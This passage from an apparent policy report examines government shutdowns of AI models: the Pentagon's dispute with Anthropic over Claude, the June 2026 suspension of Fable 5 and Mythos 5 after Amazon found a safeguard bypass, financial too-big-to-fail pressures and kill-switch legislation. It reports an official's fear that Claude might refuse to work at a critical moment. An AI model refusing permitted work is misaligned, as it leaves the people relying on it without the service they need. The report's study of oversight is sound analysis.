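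The case is harder to interpret as a test of how an institution would respond to a dangerous system. Davies's first memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", but the military kept using Claude in a war for months. Judge Lin thought the officials' actions contradicted their warnings. Days before he labelled Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force the company to supply its technology. If officials didn't really believe that Claude was dangerous, the case is evidence only of how they behave in a dispute over contract terms.

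If they did believe it, they kept a system they considered dangerous because they had nothing ready to replace it. But the danger Michael described was that Claude might refuse to work at a critical moment. Turning it off immediately would have guaranteed that it didn't work, so replacing it gradually was reasonable. Taking eight months to replace a system would be much harder to defend if it were choosing the wrong targets or leaking secrets.

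Staff may also have resisted more because nobody had shown them that Claude was malfunctioning. The contractor who spoke to Reuters said career IT staff thought the order was "stupid". They might have removed Claude willingly if they had seen it endanger soldiers. On the other hand, few regulators could put as much pressure on a system's users as Hegseth could. He could threaten careers and contracts, and he had the president's public support. An official who suspended a system used by hospitals and banks would not employ their staff.

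Having substitutes for Claude probably helped Hegseth at least as much as his authority did. The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, xAI and Google during the dispute, so most staff could switch to another model. If the order had covered every AI model, many more staff would have had to go back to Excel, and commanders would have had a much stronger case for an exemption.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute. He said any supplier might fall behind its competitors, and in March he had said, "I need redundancy." Having several suppliers should make it easier to drop one, but it does not reduce the department's reliance on AI as a whole, which may even grow as more models become available. One official told Vincent in September that staff could no longer bring work into the office unless they had run it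 through AI at least once.

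## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic turn off its two newest models worldwide. By contrast, when the Pentagon dropped Claude, the public and most businesses could still use it. Before the June order, the US government had never explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days.

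Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards.

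The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the model down. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to David Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either and the administration then acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline, which is compatible with Sacks's account.

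The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by 10 pm. The department seems to have wanted this outcome. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him that evening that the order meant the model could not remain available.

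| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
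| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

An informal request failed, but a binding order worked the same evening. Some Italians may have bypassed the ChatGPT ban, but users could not bypass this order because Anthropic had turned the models off everywhere.

### Who defended the models

Security professionals were the first to organise. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, arranged an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reverse the order. SC Media initially counted more than 100 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. Stamos was still accepting signatures on 15 June, so the final total may be higher.

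The signatories argued that what Amazon had found was not unusual. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could all do the same, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said they concerned routine defensive work. She was helping Anthropic assess the findings, so she was not neutral, but Mowshowitz had seen nobody dispute her account.

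Stamos also warned that Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws, and said it was "absolutely foolish" for the United States to shut down its best tools during a race to repair software. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that restrictions like this would leave the United States behind.

These two arguments are in tension. If other models could do everything that Fable 5 could, defenders lost little when it went offline, and if they couldn't, the government had more reason to worry about it. The signatories could answer that only the behaviour in Amazon's report was commonplace, and that Fable 5 was better than its rivals overall. That answer works less well for Mythos 5, which the letter also defended, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit weaknesses better than any other model and nearly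 all human experts.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. Amodei spent the weekend telephoning officials. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, 26% more than in the first, according to Quartz (2026). But the quarter began in April, ten weeks before the order, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists defence procurement and health care among the subjects of the lobbying, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the money went on getting Fable 5 back.

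Amazon had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, yet its warning led to the suspension. Accounts differ on why Jassy raised the matter. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up on a call about something else, while *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites a person who says the administration had asked for Amazon's feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' leading models worried him, so he may not have expected an order against Anthropic alone. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes that some observers suspected commercial rivalry, because Amazon also competes with Anthropic. After the order, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations.

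OpenAI stayed quiet while only its competitor was affected. By 18 June, Sam Altman had said nothing publicly about the dispute, and Fable 5's former customers were looking for replacements. On 26 June, OpenAI had to limit its own new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers. The company promptly objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. This is roughly what we would expect of a competitor under Olson's theory.

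Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the order's legal basis, the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, but the administration refused.

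Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thought it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written export-control law for models that people use over the internet. The order could also be challenged on free-speech grounds, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. Lawfare found at least a plausible legal framework for the order. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would win if a judge considered the merits, but that a lawsuit would probably end any hope of a political settlement. Anthropic had gone to court over the Pentagon's label, but this time it negotiated.

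### Who backed the order

Most of the order's supporters were in or close to the administration. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had pressed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The agency's trust in Anthropic had fallen after the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use an earlier Mythos model. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

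Lutnick's letter gave a related reason. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The defenders also invoked China, but they worried that it would overtake them.

Sacks said that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy White House chief of staff, accused the company of abandoning its safeguards as soon as they became commercially inconvenient. Other officials had doubts. One complained that if the controls lasted, every new model would need the government's permission, and called that "an extremely bad situation".

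The people the order was meant to protect took little part in the argument. If a hacker had used Fable 5 to attack a hospital or a bank, the victims would have had a lot at stake, but nobody could know in advance who they would be. Fable 5's customers and the security professionals, by contrast, knew what they had lost.

### Why the controls ended

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

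The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the testers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the classifier only weakly explains why the controls ended, because the testers thought highly of the safeguards without it. The tests may have mattered more, by reassuring officials who had acted on one report. Anthropic also found that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report.

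Mythos 5 probably came back first because its users were restricted. Lutnick limited it to approved organisations and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The new classifier can't be the reason, because it was for Fable 5, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

There is some evidence that personal relations mattered. Amodei kept his distance from the later talks, which involved other senior executives such as Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) reports that people close to the discussions said his hands-off role helped reduce friction. Axios credits Lutnick and Bessent with calming the dispute. Changing negotiators does not make a model safer, so if the change sped up the agreement, the remaining disagreement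 was not purely technical.

Anthropic also made concessions. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on rules for these and future models. He could reimpose the controls if it broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised officials early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing. A commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter thought the order's whole purpose was to extract concessions, because the administration likes to gain leverage over institutions it dislikes and use it this way. That would explain the deal, but a government sincerely worried about security could have asked for the same promises.

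Anthropic had a strong reason to agree. It had filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government might turn off at any moment.

Competition also gave the government a reason to settle. Some customers had switched to cheaper Chinese models, and Stamos said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. When Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Officials would probably say this about any approval, so his statement is weak evidence of what persuaded them.

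The available evidence doesn't show whether Lutnick would have lifted the controls without the classifier, or without the promises. Officials hadn't publicly explained the order by 18 June (Duncan, 2026), and on 26 June it was still unclear which of Anthropic's steps had satisfied them. The open letter's influence is the hardest to judge. It appeared two days after the order, but the controls stayed in place for another 16 days, so it didn't produce a quick reversal like the one OpenAI's board made in 2023.

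### How little depended on Fable 5

Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic turned it off. Some developers' automated tasks froze partway through, and others missed a model that one newsletter had called the best in the world for coding. In an early test that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. But three days was too short for most organisations to rebuild their work around Fable 5, or for any to lose the skills they had used the week before.

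Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure counts everyone who could have used it, so it is weak evidence of how many relied on it. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous leading model, stayed available, as did rival companies' models. Customers therefore depended on Fable 5 only to the extent that it was better than the next best model and that switching back was difficult. A few companies may have been unprepared because their software adopted Anthropic's newest model automatically, a risk that The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned about.

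Customers could also hope that the suspension would be short. In mid-June, prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied about a 55% chance that Fable 5 would return by 1 July. A company that expects a product back within weeks has little reason to pay for a campaign to save it. A suspension with no expected end would have been a much better test of whether customers would resist.

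The organisations with access to Mythos probably depended on it more. About 200 had used it before the shutdown, some since April, to find weaknesses in their own software before hackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that the order would shorten the time they had to prepare. These organisations also had the best claim to an exemption, and those in the US that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American partners and its foreign ones.

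This exemption was sensible because the government feared that hackers or foreign spies would misuse the model, and a vetted American bank was unlikely to do that. The same exemption would have been a bad idea if the model itself had been malfunctioning, because a faulty system could do the most damage at power companies and banks. Letting them regain access first because they were important would undo the shutdown where it was most needed.

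### When resistance is justified

Officials can be wrong to order a shutdown, so resistance is not always the obstacle that most of this report treats it as. In June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and, by the company's account, only verbal evidence. The people who understood the finding best worked for the developer, its rivals or security companies, and their point that other models could do the same thing was useful. If the order was a mistake, their objections were one way the government could discover it.

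An official can also misuse the power to favour one company or punish another. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board thought the administration had either overreacted to Amazon's report or used it as a pretext to renew its feud with Anthropic. Suspecting a pretext was reasonable, given the dispute over the Pentagon's contract. But hostility to Anthropic can't easily explain why the government also restricted OpenAI's new model two weeks later, even though Altman was on good enough terms with President Trump to sit beside him at a summit that month.

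A company could use the same methods against a justified order. It could send staff to Washington, call cabinet members, find experts to sign a letter and warn that China would benefit. The warning about China is particularly unhelpful for distinguishing justified orders from unjustified ones, because it sounds equally persuasive whether or not the model is dangerous. The claim that older models could do the same thing is much more useful, because outsiders can test it and it would be false if the danger were new. Mowshowitz proposed testing it by comparing how much Fable 5 and weaker models helped people attack real software.

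Mowshowitz thought the order was baseless but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when officials first asked. He reasoned that complying sets a precedent for when such a request is justified, and that a company can still dispute the request afterwards. He made an exception for cases in which officials plainly knew there was no danger and the company might never get its model back.

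The figures from the earlier examples show why this can be a good rule. If a year's suspension costs business customers $5 billion, spread evenly, an 18-day suspension costs them about $250 million. Nine mistaken orders of that length would cost a little over $2 billion in total. A tenth, justified order that removed a 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage would prevent an expected $100 billion in damage. Obeying first would therefore be worthwhile even if officials were wrong nine times out of ten, as long as they corrected their mistakes quickly.

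The calculation leaves out the harm a government could do by threatening to turn off the products of companies that criticise it. A firm that must obey before it can negotiate is also in a weak bargaining position, since it loses customers every day the talks continue. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the real problem was the lack of rules for how the government could turn off such a model.

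Anthropic also wants such rules. On the day it disabled Fable 5, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law requiring full technical proof before any order would be too slow in an emergency. Mowshowitz makes the more practical suggestion that officials who declare an emergency should get some deference at first, and then have to show that their claims are true.

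## Investors, lobbying and the too-big-to-fail comparison

When the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was a private company, so it had no public share price to fall. It went public on 19 November, and its shares lost more than 20% in less than a day during a wider fall in technology stocks, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. If the government suspended one of Anthropic's models now, savers and pension funds could lose money within minutes. Governments have rescued banks because they feared such losses would spread, and they might spare an AI system for the same reason.

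### How some banks became too big to fail

Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, nearly collapsed in May 1984. It had bought many bad oil and gas loans and paid for them with risky short-term borrowing. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of what it owed, so most of its lenders stood to lose money if it failed. When rumours spread that it was in trouble, the bank lost about 30% of its funding in ten days.

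When Continental Illinois was close to failing, regulators guaranteed all of its creditors. As Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* explains, at least 180 other banks had a lot of money at risk in Continental, and hundreds relied on it for services. Todd Conover, who supervised national banks, admitted to Congress that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

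The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, later took an 80% stake in Continental's parent company. The guarantee did not protect shareholders, who lost their investments, or managers, who lost their jobs. The R Street Institute, a think tank, therefore describes the rescue as a bailout of the bank's creditors. The bank never closed, and Bank of America bought it in 1994.

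Officials may have exaggerated the danger. Researchers who later studied other banks' share prices found mostly weak evidence that investors had expected the trouble to spread. But regulators have to act during a bank run, before anyone can do such a study. An official who had only hours to decide whether shutting down an AI system would crash the stock market would face the same problem.

In March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to absorb $30 billion of losses so that JPMorgan Chase would buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, Sherer writes that the public backlash was central to the decision not to rescue another investment bank, Lehman Brothers. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and panic spread almost immediately to the insurer AIG.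 This frightened officials into much larger rescues. The Federal Reserve rescued AIG, and Congress then supported the whole financial industry with cash, loan guarantees and purchases of bad assets.

The lobbying after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 may be closer to what an official would face after suspending an AI system. The FDIC took over the bank on a Friday. Nearly 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, and many belonged to wealthy technology investors and entrepreneurs. Over the weekend, some of these depositors warned that the entire tech industry was at risk, and on Sunday regulators guaranteed every deposit.

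Sherer argues that there was no real risk of Silicon Valley Bank's failure spreading, but also writes that it triggered the run on First Republic Bank, which failed seven weeks later. The warnings may therefore have been partly right. Either way, a small group with a lot at stake got what it wanted in two days, as we would expect from Olson's theory.

### What an expected rescue is worth

Critics of the Continental rescue complained that banks considered too big to fail could borrow more cheaply than their competitors. For example, suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. They expect to lose $1 for every $100 they lend, so they charge at least an extra 1% in interest. If they think the government would rescue the bank in four failures out of five, their expected loss falls to 20 cents. A bank with $100 billion of debt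 would then save $800 million a year, even if the government never paid anything.

The saving encourages a firm to grow and take more risks. Sherer thinks this happened to American airlines, which the government bailed out after the September 2001 attacks. In the decade before the pandemic, they paid out 96% of their free cash flow to shareholders instead of keeping it for another bad year, and in 2020 the government bailed them out again.

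In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the AI industry might need a government "backstop". She said it could "really drop the cost of the financing" and allow companies to take on more debt, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that opposes AI bailouts. Friar and Sam Altman quickly retracted the idea. Futurism's *No Bailouts* reports that Altman wrote, "we do not have or want government guarantees" for OpenAI's data centers.

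In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Her evidence was that OpenAI had sought tax credits and loan guarantees while losing heavily and making risky investments with borrowed money. A company that only wanted cheaper loans would have done the same, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was seeking entanglement deliberately. But unplanned entanglement would make a shutdown just as difficult.

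Lenders don't seem to be counting on a rescue yet. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record after Nvidia announced $750 billion of AI deals. Lenders who were certain of a rescue would have had little reason to pay for insurance. They may still expect some help, since we don't know how much the insurance would have cost if they expected none.

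### How AI companies' finances are linked

Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to spend $770 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026, according to Sherer. They are increasingly borrowing the money. In a November report, the Federal Reserve found that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centers and other advanced computing by October (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey*). That was nearly a third of all investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

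Much of what the companies owe doesn't appear as debt in their accounts. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve's figures for seven large technology companies:

| Obligation in the second quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on their balance sheets | Under $1 trillion |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion |
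| Leases that have not yet started | Nearly $1 trillion |

The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion at risk in technology companies, data center developers, related financing vehicles and utilities.

AI companies also fund one another. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 deals announced since 2023, in which investors put about $300 billion of equity into AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors were promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders, Realtid's *IMF* reports.

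Suppose a cloud company has invested in an AI developer that has promised to rent the company's data centers for ten years. If a government suspended the developer's main model, the developer would lose sales and might be unable to pay the rent. The cloud company would then lose that income, and its investment would also be worth less. Banks that had lent against the rent would worry, and the cloud company might order fewer chips. Vesti.bg's *МВФ* describes the IMF's concern about such a chain reaction, though one caused by disappointing profits rather than a shutdown.

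This chain might be much shorter if only one model were suspended. The developer's customers would still want an AI system, and the rival they moved to would need computing power. The cloud company could rent the same data centers to the rival, perhaps at a lower price. If all AI systems were halted, it would have no one to rent them to. Close substitutes therefore reduce both users' losses and the financial damage from a suspension.

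The Federal Reserve isn't sure that these links are harmful. Rich companies that guarantee their smaller partners' debts could absorb losses that would otherwise reach banks, but those rich companies could also have far more to lose than their accounts suggest. David Roche is more pessimistic in *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). He argues that risk which appears spread across many companies is actually concentrated, because a loss at one damages the others.

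The IMF has become more concerned as the borrowing has grown. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said the boom relied mainly on equity, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. In April 2026, the IMF still thought circular financing had only a modest effect on stability. By October 2026, it was warning that the consequences of a fall in AI shares "could be global", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

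### Promises not to rescue AI companies

Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked at a conference on 4 August 2026, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" (CNA's *Fed's Schmid says finances around AI buildout merit watching*). In September, he asked instead about a "too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem", meaning the whole network of companies and contracts (CNA's *Fed's Schmid*). The ecosystem is a better focus when considering shutdown, because one developer may be replaceable even if the industry is not.

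David Sacks made the same distinction, perhaps unintentionally. Gill reports in *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* that, after Friar's remarks, Sacks promised no federal bailout for AI and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Later that month, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". Sherer disputes this, citing later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to US output in 2025. If Sacks was right both times, a government could let any one developer fail but would struggle to let them all fail, or to turn them all off.

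Democrats have tried to rule out rescues of AI companies in advance. On 19 November 2026, Senator Adam Schiff wrote that "No AI company is too big to fail", and Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that he planned a Senate resolution to that effect. Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters had already introduced one in the House. Senator Ron Wyden left more room for a rescue, telling Quartz that he would not approve one without "vigorous oversight" in place first.

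The House resolution, which would not be legally binding, calls on Congress to refuse both money and "exceptional regulatory support" to companies that face collapse because of trouble in the AI market, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A regulator that left a dangerous model running because its developer would otherwise go bankrupt would arguably be providing such support.

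Promises like these are much easier to make before a crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after 2008 partly to end bailouts, but in 2023 regulators guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits. Members of Congress who now oppose rescuing AI companies might change their minds if their constituents' pensions were collapsing.

The promises do show that being big makes enemies. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain supported in the 1770s with subsidies and protective laws because the empire relied on it for trade and administration. Leicht warns that AI developers who exaggerate how indispensable they are could damage support for the whole industry. An official might even find it easier to suspend a model if its developer had just asked for public money.

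### A bankrupt developer's model can keep running

Rescuing a company and keeping its AI system on are separate decisions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | The model keeps running | The model stops |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer survives** | Normal business, or a successful bailout | A suspension like that of Fable 5 |
| **The developer fails** | A new owner takes over the model | Nobody can or will pay to run it |

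Anthropic survived the suspension of its two newest models and went public five months later. A developer might not do so well if it had only one model or if the suspension lasted years.

Bankruptcy law often tries to achieve the opposite case, in which the company fails and its model continues. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can hold off its creditors while it restructures its debts. Sherer argues that this works badly for large banks, because it could freeze deposits for months or years, but that "tech companies are not banks" and could go through it safely. Tech companies don't hold the money that households need to pay their bills. If a developer's debts were too large to restructure, it could sell its model's weights and its data center contracts.

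Penn Central, a large American railroad, is an older example. Its executives asked for a rescue in 1970, and President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported the request, but Congress refused and the company went bankrupt. Congress then passed laws to save the useful parts of the railroad, which led to the creation of Amtrak, the publicly funded passenger service, in 1971. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, in which failed developers would become national laboratories under democratic control.

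Sherer's weakest claim is that AI isn't important enough to save. Sherer writes that generative AI breaks down on even moderately complex tasks, whereas AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the leading models as expertly solving complex, multistep problems on their own. But this doesn't weaken the case for bankruptcy, because if a model is useful and cheap enough to run, somebody will want to buy it, and customers can keep using it without a bailout of the old shareholders.

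Cloud computing is a harder case because many other businesses run on the same data centers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airports, courts and hospitals. If an AI market crash bankrupted a cloud provider, a government might reasonably pay to keep its data centers open. It could still order the provider to stop running one dangerous model.

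### When a rescue and a shutdown collide

A government that rescues a developer may end up defending its model. Suppose it had guaranteed $50 billion of the developer's debt, as Friar's backstop might have involved. If it then suspended the developer's main model and the developer defaulted, taxpayers would have to cover the lenders' losses. The guarantee would therefore give the treasury a new reason to oppose the shutdown. Nationalisation would remove the private shareholders but leave the government owning the system it might need to turn off.

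A falling stock market can also turn even a government with no money at stake into a defender. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November 2026 over a scandal about his private life that also raised questions about possible breaches of export rules. By 20 November, the company had lost $1.5 trillion in market value, and the Nasdaq index had just had its worst week since 2020. President Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and it did. The company regained nearly $1 trillion in a day, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), a report that describes Trump's intervention as a bailout.

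As in OpenAI's 2023 reversal, outsiders made a board undo its own decision within days, and this time one of them was President Trump. No public money changed hands, however, and nobody proposed turning anything off. If Trump would do this for a chief executive, he might well do it for a model that earns far more than any executive does. But his motives are hard to separate. Huang is his friend, and Trump made up to $15 million on his own Nvidia shares that day. AP also reports that he generally dislikes anything that could hold back the industry, which he believes drives the stock market.

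The timing of a shutdown order can limit the initial shock. The order suspending Fable 5 reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, and regulators used a weekend to decide what to do about Silicon Valley Bank. A few days' delay gives officials time to explain the danger and prepare support for banks, though it also gives the company's allies time to call the White House.

An official's decision to suspend an AI system could depend on how much weight they give to a fall in share prices. In the earlier example, a dangerous system might cause $1 trillion of damage, and suspending it would cost business customers $5 billion, so suspending it was worthwhile if the probability of disaster was above 0.5%. Suppose the suspension would also wipe $1 trillion off share prices. An official who simply added this to the $5 billion would never suspend the system, because doing so would seem to cost more than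 the disaster.

It would be a mistake to equate a fall in share prices with damage to the economy. Some of the lost value would be future profits that go to rivals instead, and some might have been a bubble. If the model really is dangerous, its developer's shares were already overpriced.

The official should count how the fall affects everyone else. Suppose shareholders cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose, which costs the economy $30 billion. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a financial crisis costing $1 trillion, which adds an expected cost of $50 billion.

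| What the official counts | Cost of the suspension | Probability of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses only | $5 billion | Above 0.5% |
| Also the fall in spending | $35 billion | Above 3.5% |
| Also the risk of a financial crisis | $85 billion | Above 8.5% |
| All of these, with support that cuts the risk of a crisis to 1% | $45 billion | Above 4.5% |

At a 10% probability of disaster, the suspension would be worthwhile in every row. At 5%, it would be worthwhile only if the government could calm the financial system. The answer depends heavily on the invented 5% chance of a financial crisis. Real officials would have little idea of the true figure, and a company that wanted to keep its model on would have an incentive to suggest a high one.

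The support in the last row might look like the rescue of Continental, in which the government protected the bank's creditors to stop panic from spreading but let the shareholders lose everything. After a suspension, a central bank could lend to the banks that had financed the developer while the model stayed off. The IMF thinks high debts have left governments with less room to respond to a shock, so this may be harder now than it was in 1984 or 2008. It also found that, in a severe downturn, banks holding 22% of the world's bank assets would fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

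### What the industry has sought from government

A government can also help a company without giving it money. The law professor Cheryl Block calls measures such as tax relief or exemptions from regulation *covert bailouts*, because voters may not notice them. West (2026) told a Senate committee in June that a bailout of the AI industry was "arguably already underway". In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer point to looser rules for data center debt and a bill containing many of the energy policies the industry wants. These measures would make AI cheaper to build, but they would not prevent an official from turning a model off.

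Protection from lawsuits could make shutdowns rarer. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that on 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. They think this would protect AI developers whose systems hack into other companies. A developer that didn't have to fear lawsuits like those over GPT-4o would have one less reason to turn off a harmful model voluntarily, so officials would have to order more of the shutdowns that lawsuits now encourage.

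Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in an opinion article for RedState that he suspects the largest AI companies want a general version of this protection in return for accepting regulation. American vaccine makers already have something similar, since a federal programme handles many injury claims. Kendal admits there is "scant evidence" that AI companies are seeking such an arrangement.

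In September, the heads of several leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. AP describes his approach as encouraging the industry to police itself. A voluntary audit might reveal that a model was dangerous, but the developer could still leave it on.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but it is still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

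The bill would fine a company $20 million for every day that it defied an emergency order. That would ruin the smallest developers the bill covers, which might earn only about $1.4 million a day from the system, but it might not deter the largest. In March 2026, Anthropic was on course to earn $19 billion a year, or about $52 million a day. If half of a similar company's income came from one model, keeping that model on would bring in $26 million a day, more than the fine. Running the model also costs money, and few customers or investors would be comfortable with a company that openly defied the government. Still, a fine that rose with the developer's revenue would remove the financial incentive to defy an order.

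## When governments shut down things people relied on

Governments have closed power stations, military bases and public agencies that people depended on. Single cases can support either view of whether people who depend on an AI system would stop it from being turned off. TikTok still runs in the United States although Congress voted to ban it under its Chinese owner, while Germany has shut down its nuclear reactors. Counting every case of one kind is fairer, and political scientists have done this for government agencies.

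### How often governments abolish their agencies

An agency usually has supporters among its staff, clients and legislators. Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that most of the older ones still existed. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed agencies created after 1946 and found that most had ended. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) did the same for the bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government set up in his first term, during the Depression.

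| Study | Agencies followed | Followed until | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
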